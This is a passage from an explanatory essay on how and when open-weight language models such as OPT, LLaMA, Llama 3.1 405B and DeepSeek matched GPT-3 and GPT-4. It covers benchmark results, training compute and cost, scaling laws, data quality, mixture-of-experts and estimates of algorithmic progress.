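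Public voting gives a second reason to think Llama 3 70B matched GPT-4. In *What’s up with Llama 3?* (2024), LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, examined why a model of that size had climbed to the top of its English leaderboard within weeks. Llama 3 70B won 50.7% of its contests with the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, 48.6% with the January 2024 version and 47.7% with the April 2024 version. Each pairing had between a few hundred and about 1,400 decided contests, so none of these results differs reliably from an even split. On that evidence, an open-weight model had matched GPT-4's successors 13 months after GPT-4 came out.

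The result depends heavily on what people asked. LMSYS had GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt for seven signs of difficulty, such as whether it required a specific answer, technical accuracy or several steps of reasoning. Llama 3 70B's win rate against the top models fell from about 50% to about 40% as prompts showed more of these signs. It won around 60% of contests on open-ended creative requests and did worst on closed questions such as logic puzzles. Roughly 27% of Arena prompts counted as hard, too few to lower the overall win rate much.

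Llama 3 70B also wrote in a friendlier, more excitable style than its rivals and used more exclamation marks. These traits appeared somewhat more often in the contests it won, but the difference was small, and LMSYS did not conclude that style explained its success. Duplicate prompts and unusually active voters had almost no effect on its results.

Llama 3 70B was also a narrower product. Meta intended the April models for use in English and did not add support for long inputs and tool use until July. Llama 3 70B arguably matched GPT-4 in casual English conversation, but not in general.

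### Images, languages, long inputs and daily use

Most of these scores come from text tests, largely in English, but GPT-4 could also interpret images, an ability OpenAI made widely available in September 2023 as GPT-4V. Meta had built add-ons that let Llama 3 handle images, video and speech, but it withheld them in July 2024 because they were still under development. Its first Llama with image input, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, came out on September 24, 2024, a year after GPT-4V and 18 months after GPT-4. Epoch AI gives that model an ECI of 125.6, the same as the March 2023 GPT-4, but this does not establish that it read images equally well. Epoch AI also lists an earlier large open-weight model that could read images, Qwen2-VL-72B, released four weeks before Llama 3.2 90B Vision.

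Tests in languages other than English gave conflicting results. On MMLU questions that Meta had machine-translated into seven languages, 405B scored 83.2%, against 80.2% for the January GPT-4. But when people judged answers in Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese, they preferred GPT-4 by 31.1% to 19.7%. Both results can be true, because MMLU measures whether answers are correct, not how well they are written. Only about 8% of Llama 3's pretraining tokens were multilingual.

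The earlier Llama 3 70B had a much larger weakness of this kind. *Polyrating* (2024), a study that splits Arena-style ratings by language and task, rates it at 1224 for English prompts, seven points below the November 2023 GPT-4 Turbo, but 130 points below that model for Chinese prompts. Under the usual Elo formula, Llama 3 70B would win about 49% of votes against GPT-4 Turbo in English and 32% in Chinese.

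Llama 3.1 405B did worse still in Estonian, which it did not officially support. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared models' answers and gave GPT-4o a win score of 0.677 and 405B a score of 0.428. The smaller Llama 3.1 70B did better than 405B, at 0.473. Claude was also one of the models being compared, but human raters produced nearly the same ranking and also preferred the 70B. The benchmark did not include the original GPT-4, so it shows only that 405B was far from matching GPT-4o in Estonian.

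Llama 3.1 405B had an advantage over GPT-4 on long inputs. It accepts up to 128,000 tokens, while the March 2023 GPT-4 had too small a context window for WeirdML. It also beat the January 2024 GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions about whole novels, with 83.4% correct to 72.1%. GPT-4 was better at finding facts hidden in long documents, scoring 100% to 405B's 98.1%. Both models scored 95.2% on a third test, QuALITY, but that score and its 9.1-point margin of error imply a set of only 21 questions, of which each model got 20 right.

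Early opinions of Llama 3.1 405B were more favorable about its benchmark results than about its usefulness in practice. In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, the programmer Willison placed its benchmark results in the "GPT-4+ class". Some early users thought it was a strong model but less useful in practice than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one complaint was that it lacked image input and a well-developed API. Meta's own human comparison also suggests that it was less useful than GPT-4o.

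Meta acknowledged that the 405B model was also challenging for the average developer to run, since it needed significant computing resources and expertise. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 810 gigabytes. Meta halved that by storing each parameter in eight bits, which let the model run on a single server. Most people who wanted a downloadable model with GPT-4's abilities would still have had to rent access to it from a hosting company.

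### GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o as moving targets

When Meta released 405B, OpenAI had been selling GPT-4 Turbo for eight and a half months and GPT-4o for ten weeks, so "GPT-4" could have meant any of several models that summer. The lag was only 180 days when measured from the January 2024 snapshot that Meta used for comparison.

The comparison with GPT-4o is closer. Fortune (2024), summarising that year's *State of AI Report*, listed 405B among the models that had equalled or narrowly surpassed GPT-4o on some benchmarks. On the ECI, the chat version of 405B scores 0.4 points below the first GPT-4o, a difference well within the noise. The first open-weight chat model in Epoch AI's data to score above that GPT-4o is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, from September 17, 2024, which leads by 0.03 points. Qwen2.5-72B followed two days later and led by more than a point. These dates would put the lag behind GPT-4o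 at about four months.

Cloutier and colleagues date the match later, to December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on their composite against GPT-4o's 95.5. They describe Qwen2.5-72B as close, at about a sixth of 405B's size. DeepSeek V3 has the stronger claim to have clearly matched GPT-4o, since its ECI of 132.3 is more than three points above every version of GPT-4o in Epoch AI's data. It was also among the top three models in the Estonian test, where 405B did badly.

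DeepSeek V3 looks less advanced on a harder set of tests, where yaroslavvb finds that it scored about the same as Claude 3 Opus, a closed model released ten weeks before GPT-4o. That gives a backward lag of 9.8 months, the widest in yaroslavvb's series. By contrast, *How far behind are open models?*, which combines 17 public and private benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek V3's release. The two disagree partly because the release of DeepSeek R1 that January changed which open-weight model was best.

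Cloutier and colleagues argue that OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster, not smarter. If they are right, open-weight developers were trying to match a level of capability that had nearly stopped rising. OpenAI's work on a smarter model was meanwhile going into what became o1.

The ECI scores mostly support this. OpenAI's score rose by less than three points in the 14 months from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4o (May 2024), while Meta's base models gained about 13 points in the year between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 405B. But "not smarter" is too strong. GPT-4o beat the January 2024 GPT-4 by 12 points on both MATH and GPQA in Meta's tests, and speed and price matter least on those two.

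OpenAI's priorities can help explain why open-weight models came so close to the best closed ones in 2024, but cannot explain how long it took to match the GPT-4 of March 2023, because OpenAI's later releases did not change the level of performance that open-weight models had to reach.

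## Computing power as an explanation

Computing power explains a good deal about when open-weight models caught up with OpenAI's and who could attempt it, but not everything. Llama 3.1 405B fits the explanation that open-weight developers caught up once they could afford training runs as large as OpenAI's. It took more computation to train than any earlier open-weight model, and probably more than GPT-4. But several open-weight models matched an OpenAI flagship with far less training compute than the flagship used, and DeepSeek-V2 came close to GPT-4 with about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated compute.

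### Training compute, model by model

"Disclosed" marks totals that the developer published. The other figures are estimates, mostly from Epoch AI. Each ratio is a model's compute divided by that of the flagship it followed.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Disclosed or estimated | Ratio to flagship |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (flagship) | 3.14 × 10²³ | Disclosed | 1 |
| OPT-175B | 3.15 × 10²³ | Estimated | 1.0 |
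| BLOOM | 3.9 × 10²³ | Estimated | 1.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | 7.8 × 10²² | Estimated | 0.25 |
| LLaMA 65B | 5.5 × 10²³ | Estimated | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 (flagship) | Unknown | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.1 × 10²³ | Estimated | Unknown |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.7 × 10²³ | Estimated | Unknown |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | Estimated | Unknown |
| GPT-4 (flagship) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Estimated | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Estimated | 0.05 |
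| Qwen2-72B | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Estimated | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | Estimated | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Disclosed | 1.8 |

The estimates vary in quality. The figures for OPT-175B and BLOOM come from the standard formula, with 300 billion tokens for OPT and 366 billion for BLOOM. For Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI used two methods. Meta reported 1.72 million hours on Nvidia's A100 processors, which comes to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. The standard formula, based on parameters and tokens, gives 8.4 × 10²³, and the listed figure lies between the two. The two methods agree less well for Llama 3 70B, giving 9.8 × 10²⁴ and 6.3 × 10²⁴ respectively, so even an estimate based on published details can be off by a quarter.

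The compute figure for Mixtral is less reliable because Mistral AI did not publish how much text it trained the model on. For a model with 13 billion active parameters, 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP corresponds to about 10 trillion tokens of training text. If Mixtral was trained on half as many tokens, it used half as much compute.

The GPT-4 figure is the least certain and the most important. Epoch AI calls it a rough estimate, made with much less information than it has for most models, and gives a 90% confidence interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵. Across that range, Llama 3.1 405B used between 0.9 and 4.6 times as much compute as GPT-4, so it probably used more. DeepSeek-V2 used between an eighth and a forty-third as much as GPT-4. Qwen2-72B and Llama 3.1 70B also used less than GPT-4, even at the bottom of the range.

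### Cases that fit and cases that do not

The GPT-3 catch-up mostly fits the prediction. OPT-175B used the same compute as GPT-3, BLOOM used somewhat more, and LLaMA 65B, the first open-weight model clearly better than GPT-3, used almost twice as much as GPT-3.

LLaMA 13B does not fit this explanation, because it scored slightly higher than GPT-3 on most of the published tests with a quarter of the compute. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, released a year earlier, used 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifth more than LLaMA 13B, but was clearly worse than GPT-3 on most tests. A developer could get a much better model from the same amount of compute in 2023 than in 2022.

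For GPT-4, the prediction holds for 405B and roughly holds for Mistral Large 2, whose weights Mistral AI released one day later for non-commercial use. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4 each used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, and Mistral Large 2 has a slightly higher ECI score.

DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2-72B are exceptions if their near misses on the ECI count as matches. Llama 3.1 70B is another, though it only just reached the score of GPT-4's March 2023 version. The clearest exception is DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, which was well ahead of GPT-4 and used 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute.

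DeepSeek-V2's low figure partly reflects its mixture-of-experts design. It has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion for each token, and Epoch AI counts only the active ones:

6 × (21 × 10⁹) × (8.1 × 10¹²) = 1.02 × 10²⁴ FLOP

If every parameter had been active, training on the same text would have taken about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than half the GPT-4 estimate.

It is unclear whether the prediction holds for GPT-3.5, because Epoch AI lists no compute figure for it. Llama 2 70B and Mixtral each used about two and a half times as much compute as GPT-3, so they fit the prediction only if GPT-3.5 used no more than that. It may have used more, since two closed models with almost the same ECI score as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Inflection AI's Inflection-1 took about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP and Anthropic's Claude 2 about 3.9 × 10²⁴. But GPT-3.5 Turbo may have been unusually small, which would make these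 comparisons misleading.

The answer for GPT-3.5 also depends on which model is counted as ending the lag. On the composite that Cloutier and colleagues use, it was 405B, which almost certainly used far more compute than GPT-3.5. On the ECI, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 model also scored higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it used only 4.0 × 10²³ FLOP. 405B used 95 times as much.

More compute did not always produce a better model either. Falcon-180B used 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly five times as much as Llama 2 70B, but scored lower on the ECI. Extra compute does have a large effect when one developer trains several sizes of a model in much the same way. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 used about ten times as much compute as the 7-billion version and scored almost 18 points higher. DeepSeek-V2, released ten months after Llama 2 70B, used only about a quarter more compute and scored 9 points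 higher, so compute can't account for much of that improvement.

### When open-weight runs reached the flagships' size

Timing is better evidence for the compute explanation. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists 81 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. OPT-175B was the first of them that people could download. Open-weight developers therefore reached GPT-3's level of compute and roughly its ability with the same release, 23 months after GPT-3.

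Open-weight models took longer to start approaching GPT-4's training compute. By April 2024, 38 of the 81 models were downloadable, but 86% of those had used between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, at most about a twentieth of the GPT-4 estimate. Falcon-180B had used the most, roughly a fifth of the estimate. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron-4 340B came close in June 2024, with 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Llama 3.1 405B passed the estimate in July, 16 months after GPT-4's release. The lag in ability was also 16 months.

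For both GPT-3 and GPT-4, the best-supported date for an open-weight model matching it is also the date on which an open-weight run first matched its compute. This would be quite a coincidence if compute played no part, but there are only two cases, and 11 weeks before the second, DeepSeek-V2 had come very close to GPT-4 with far less compute. Large runs like Meta's appear to have been one way to catch up with GPT-4, but not the only way.

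### The falling price of a training run

OPT-175B needed as much computation as GPT-3 but cost much less. Cottier, in the Rethink Priorities study, estimated the compute bills as follows, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Total, with experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |

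By the central estimates, the final run became seven times cheaper in two years and the whole project eight times cheaper. The ranges for GPT-3 are very wide, so at the extremes the final run could have become anywhere from 2 to 22 times cheaper.

Better chips explain most of the fall in training cost. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 processors, and Meta trained OPT on the newer A100s, which Cottier describes as up to six times more efficient. The two training runs support that figure. OpenAI used about 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days, averaging about 25 trillion operations per second on each chip. Zhang and colleagues at Meta got up to 147 trillion from each A100. By 2022 the two chips cost about the same to rent, so most of the extra speed lowered the cost of training.

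Software also contributed. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) reports a training speed per chip about 17% higher than Nvidia's researchers had published for similar hardware. Meta achieved this by combining its method for splitting a model across many processors with Nvidia's freely available training code.

Developers had to do more than buy computing power. Meta's 992 processors could have finished the run in about 25 days at top speed, but Zhang and colleagues describe two months of training interrupted by hardware failures. They had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and took more than 100 machines out of service. Several times the model's errors suddenly grew, and they had to go back to an earlier saved copy. Meta AI adds that experiments before the final run can use ten times as much compute as the run itself. Cottier's totals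 are lower, at about four times the final run for GPT-3 and three and a half times for OPT.

The price kept falling after OPT. To estimate the compute behind Mistral Large, a closed model from February 2024, Epoch AI started from a report that Mistral AI had spent less than €20 million on training it. It assumed a rental price of €1.90 an hour for Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, and that the chips ran at 30% of their top speed. On those assumptions, €20 million buys 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same rate gives these prices for the other final runs:

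- GPT-3: about €0.6 million
- Mixtral: about €1.4 million
- GPT-4: about €37 million, using the central estimate of its compute
- Llama 3.1 405B: about €68 million

These figures give a sense of scale, but they are not what the developers paid, and they leave out experiments, salaries and failed runs. By early 2024 a new company could afford many training runs of GPT-3's size, but one of GPT-4's size was still a major investment.

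### Who paid for the open models

Meta paid for OPT and all the Llama models. Its training clusters grew in two years from 992 A100s for OPT-175B to as many as 16,000 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI notes that the 405B run reached 38% to 41% of the H100's top speed, or roughly 390 trillion operations per second per chip. At that rate, 16,000 chips running without a break would finish the run's 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in about 70 days. The OPT cluster would have needed more than eight years for the same work, and the 96 A100s that EleutherAI used for GPT-NeoX-20B would have needed over a century.

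Two French public research bodies, GENCI and the CNRS, gave BigScience about €3 million worth of computing time to train BLOOM on Jean Zay, a state-owned supercomputer near Paris. Hugging Face, an AI company that hosts downloadable models, started the project and supplied some of its main engineers.

Mistral AI relied on venture capital, raising €105 million in June 2023, within weeks of its founding and half a year before it released Mixtral. At the rental rate above, Mixtral's final training run would have cost little more than 1% of that.

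The Chinese models had corporate backers. Alibaba developed Qwen2-72B, and DeepSeek belongs to the founder of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that bought thousands of Nvidia chips before DeepSeek existed. The government of Abu Dhabi funds the institute that made Falcon-180B.

All these backers could spend millions on a model and then let others have it for little or nothing. Fewer organizations could do both than could afford the training. Some had trained models before OPT but kept them private, so compute alone can't explain the 23-month delay.

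### Compute as the main obstacle

Cottier concluded that the biggest obstacle to developing models like GPT-3 was access to compute, followed by engineering expertise. The cost estimates in the Rethink Priorities study support this. For an average project of this kind, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 81. Total compute cost about 31 times as much as gathering the raw text for GPT-3 (7 to 97).

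The list of developers that succeeded supports the same explanation. Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known model of this class from the two years after GPT-3 came from either a machine-learning company with more than $10 million in capital or a partnership between such a company and a university or state body. No university, volunteer group or very small company had managed it alone. Donated computing time also sped up development, more than anything except the publicity about what GPT-3 could do.

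The case for computing power as the explanation has limits. Cottier's definition of a GPT-3-like model required at least 10²³ FLOP of training compute, so every model in the study needed a lot of compute by definition. LLaMA 13B, which came out two months after the study, would have fallen below the threshold despite outscoring GPT-3 on most tests. The salary figures also leave out benefits and recruiting costs, and a skill can be scarce even when paying for it takes up little of the budget.

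Money and skill could partly replace each other. Cottier estimated that a team with about $2 million for compute would need talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, a team could afford to waste more, so four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training large models might be enough.

A shortage of compute did not hold back the richest developers. Google and DeepMind already had the processors, data and engineers, but in Cottier's account they weren't convinced that a much larger language model would be worth building. The shortage explains why EleutherAI had to stop at 20 billion parameters, but not why Google took longer than DeepMind to surpass GPT-3.

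### Keeping up on a tenth of the compute

The difference in resources persisted into 2025, when Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese open-weight developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the compute might keep up: discovering better methods faster than its richer rivals, copying the methods they discover, or training on text that their models generate.

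Each of these narrows the gap only if it gives more help to the developer with less compute. If both sides become three times as efficient, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. Epoch AI doubts that developers with less compute discover methods faster, since testing a new method at scale takes a lot of compute, and it points out that each side can copy the other. It thinks training on a stronger model's output does favour the side with less compute and could narrow the gap several times over, but probably not tenfold. It describes the evidence as limited and does not rule out a larger effect.

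DeepSeek-V2 came close to GPT-4 on a twentieth of the compute, but this does not contradict Epoch AI, which is asking whether a poorer developer can keep level with rivals that are also improving. The GPT-4 of March 2023 was a fixed target. Any improvement in methods between then and May 2024 helped DeepSeek approach it, even if OpenAI had the same improvement and was using it in newer models. Matching an old flagship on far less compute is therefore much easier than matching the current one, and it is weak evidence that the poorer developer is catching up with the leader.

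DeepSeek R1, which followed OpenAI's o1 closely on some benchmarks in January 2025, is a harder case for Epoch AI's conclusion. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for o1, which would make the gap tenfold. The o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little extra compute to turn it into a reasoning model.

All these ratios compare final training runs, but most of the compute at AI companies goes to experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though they can learn from the leading companies. DeepSeek-V2's final run may have taken a twentieth of GPT-4's compute, but the ratio between DeepSeek's and OpenAI's total compute, including experiments, could be different.

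## Data and training efficiency as an explanation

LLaMA 13B slightly outscored GPT-3 with a quarter of the training compute, and DeepSeek-V2 nearly matched GPT-4 with about a twentieth. Their developers got more out of each operation by training smaller models on much more text and choosing that text better. DeepSeek also ran each token through only part of its model. The efficiency gains that researchers have measured individually are large enough to explain LLaMA 13B's result, but probably not DeepSeek-V2's. The size of the unexplained gap depends on a rough estimate of GPT-4's compute.

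### The Chinchilla result

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind looked for the best balance between model size and training text for a fixed amount of compute. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. A developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 3.2 times larger and train it on 3.2 times as much text.

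*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had advised making the model 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters and which developers lower during a run. The 2020 study used the same learning-rate schedule for every run. A model measured partway through a long schedule scores worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, and this skewed the comparison towards large models. Many of the study's models also had fewer than 100 million parameters.

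Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens for Gopher. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on 51 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that became a rule of thumb, while GPT-3 was trained on 1.7. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on at least 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times as many as OpenAI used.

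### The loss formula applied to GPT-3 and LLaMA 13B

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because nobody can be certain what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the extra error from limited model size and limited training. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

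For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and LLaMA 13B, with 13 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, the terms are:

- GPT-3: 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.00
- LLaMA 13B: 1.69 + 0.148 + 0.179 = 2.02

The two predictions are nearly equal. A loss of 2.00 means the model gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 13.5%, and a loss of 2.02 means about 13.3%. GPT-3's limited size added little to its loss, but its short training added four times as much. By this formula, a model of about 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would reach GPT-3's loss with the least compute, a third of what GPT-3 used. LLaMA 13B was close to that size and amount of training data.

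However, the published constants are not quite right. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a chart in the DeepMind paper and refitted the formula. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the paper's lead authors confirmed. The DeepMind paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which distorted the predictions. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, while the new fit is consistent with the 20 that DeepMind chose. The new constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

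With these constants, GPT-3's predicted loss is 2.01 and LLaMA 13B's is 2.05. To close that gap, a 13-billion-parameter model would need about 5.7 trillion tokens and more compute than GPT-3's training used. The most compute-efficient way to reach GPT-3's loss would save only about 40% of the compute, not two-thirds. The new constants also have wide margins of error, but they suggest that a better balance between model size and training text accounts for only part of LLaMA 13B's 75% saving in compute.

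The formula does not account for anything else that helped. DeepMind fitted it to its own text, while OpenAI and Meta used other text and split it into tokens differently, so the real losses of GPT-3 and LLaMA 13B are not directly comparable. Meta also changed some details of the network. Both predictions are extrapolations, since GPT-3 had far more parameters than any model in the experiments and LLaMA 13B was trained on twice as many tokens as any of them. A lower loss also does not guarantee a higher score on any particular benchmark.

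### Tokens per parameter from OPT to Llama 3.1

Open-weight developers soon moved away from GPT-3's ratio. Most of the token counts below come from Epoch AI's *Training tokens per parameter*.

| Model | Released | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 366 billion | 2.1 |
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | 1.4 trillion | 22 |
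| LLaMA 13B | February 2023 | 1 trillion | 77 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.5 trillion | 19 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 214 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 8.1 trillion | 34 |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 7 trillion | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 trillion | 39 |

The ratio of training tokens to parameters rose tenfold in the seven months between BLOOM and LLaMA 65B. In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that the ratio in open-weight models had grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. Recent models had processed about 20 times as much text per parameter as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Epoch AI counted only active parameters, so part of that growth reflects the spread of mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V2's ratio is 34 counting all its parameters and 386 counting only the active ones.

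Llama 3.1 405B does not follow the trend. Meta trained it on about as much text as Llama 3 70B but gave it almost six times the parameters. Its ratio of 39 tokens per parameter may still be near the optimum, since Besiroglu and colleagues could only narrow the best ratio to between 4 and 40 for training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

### Why developers train past the optimum

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. It doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, so a smaller model needs less compute every time someone uses it.

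Llama 3 70B illustrates the trade-off. By the re-estimated formula, Meta could have reached the same loss with about 187 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, using 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The standard formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the model Meta actually trained, about 70% more. However, the 70B model needs roughly 230 billion fewer operations for each token it processes, which offsets the extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens of use. These figures are rough because nobody fitted the constants to Meta's data.

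When a company releases a model's weights, users pay most of the cost of running the model and need enough memory to hold it. At two bytes per parameter, the 187-billion-parameter model would need about 370 gigabytes, and Llama 3 70B needs 140.

### Filtering and the data mix

Developers filter web text to remove duplicates and junk, and some keep only the pages that another program rates as informative. Developers also choose how much of each kind of text to include. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected in 2022 that larger datasets would help only if the text was good.

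Estimates of the benefit vary. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) discusses a large comparison of web datasets by Li and colleagues (2024), who claimed a tenfold gain in training efficiency for their own new dataset. Most of the older datasets, however, were within a factor of three of one another.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examines attempts to re-create GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. In one, Andrej Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model's score on the HellaSwag test using fewer than 30 billion tokens of text selected for educational value. OpenAI had probably used about 100 billion tokens, but it had also trained on the same text many times, which is inefficient. Gundlach therefore attributes a two- to fourfold reduction in training data to better text alone. Even that reduction may be specific to HellaSwag,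 because educational text may happen to suit the test.

The training data mix matters most for individual skills. For example, further training on code put Code Llama 34B far ahead of the larger Llama 2 70B on HumanEval. By 2024, Meta was building this focus on particular skills into pretraining. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the mix as about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% other languages.

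Better text can also change the best balance between model size and the amount of training data. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, DeepSeek's researchers found that high-quality text favours a larger model trained on fewer tokens per parameter.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, argues that better data may account for most of the recent efficiency gains. One of its examples is Microsoft's Phi series, whose developers relied heavily on text written by other models. This is consistent with the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3, which has a high ECI score for a model trained with so little compute.

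### Mixture-of-experts

In an ordinary ("dense") network, every token uses every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers have several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8x7B has eight experts in each of these layers and uses two for each token. All tokens share the rest of the network, so the total is 47 billion parameters and not 8 × 7 = 56 billion.

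| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active | Training operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (dense) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 100% | 420 billion |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% | 78 billion |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 236 billion | 21 billion | 9% | 126 billion |

Mixtral used less than a fifth as much compute per token as Meta's Llama 2 70B. But its mixture-of-experts design saves less compute than the share of active parameters suggests, because a dense model with all 47 billion parameters active would probably beat Mixtral if trained on the same text. Gundlach and colleagues estimate from other researchers' experiments that mixture-of-experts roughly halves the compute needed for a given result. Early evidence also suggested that the benefit shrinks in very large models, although Hoffmann and colleagues note that this evidence came from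 training runs with a fixed amount of text.

The design saves no memory, since the router may send the next token to any expert. DeepSeek-V2 uses little compute per token, but its weights take up 472 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

### Llama 2's human data

Llama 2 came close to ChatGPT in conversation because Meta paid people to produce post-training data, not because pretraining was more efficient. According to *Llama 2*, annotators supplied 27,540 examples of instructions with good answers. Meta found that these worked better than the millions of available public examples, many of which were of poor quality.

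Annotators then chose the better of two answers from the model more than a million times. Meta used these choices to train two reward models for reinforcement learning, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It collected the choices in weekly batches so that annotators were judging answers from recent versions of the model.

This took little compute but a lot of paid work, which most open-weight developers could not afford. The paid work may not have been essential. The Allen Institute for AI built Tulu-2-DPO-70B on the same Llama 2 base model without Meta's comparisons, relying partly on answers and ratings from GPT-4. In December 2023, Arena's voters rated it 33 points above Llama 2-Chat.

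### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers often combine all these improvements, except the human data, into a single rate that measures how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same result. They call this algorithmic progress, although it usually includes gains from better data.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that others usually start from. They gathered results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction. They then added time to the Chinchilla formula, assuming that better methods multiply the effective number of parameters and tokens by a constant factor each year:

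effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)

effective tokens = D × e^(b × years)

Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute a later developer needs to match an earlier model falls nearly threefold each year. Even so, the study attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models to greater compute and the rest to better methods.

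Their estimate covers only pretraining, and it cannot separate better text from better use of the same text. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could badly bias the result, and Epoch AI accepts that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements directly. They trained small networks, removed improvements such as newer activation functions, and measured how much more compute the networks then needed. Taken together, the changes they tested since 2012 saved less than tenfold at this scale. But the switch to the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 and all the later models use, saved more as models grew. Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023, they estimated these savings:

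- 352-fold from the switch to transformers
- 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla balance
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted, including mixture-of-experts

Multiplied together, the gains in training efficiency come to about 3,400-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The conference abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total of 6,930-fold, and the difference shows how sensitive the extrapolation is. The paper's largest network had only 29 million parameters.

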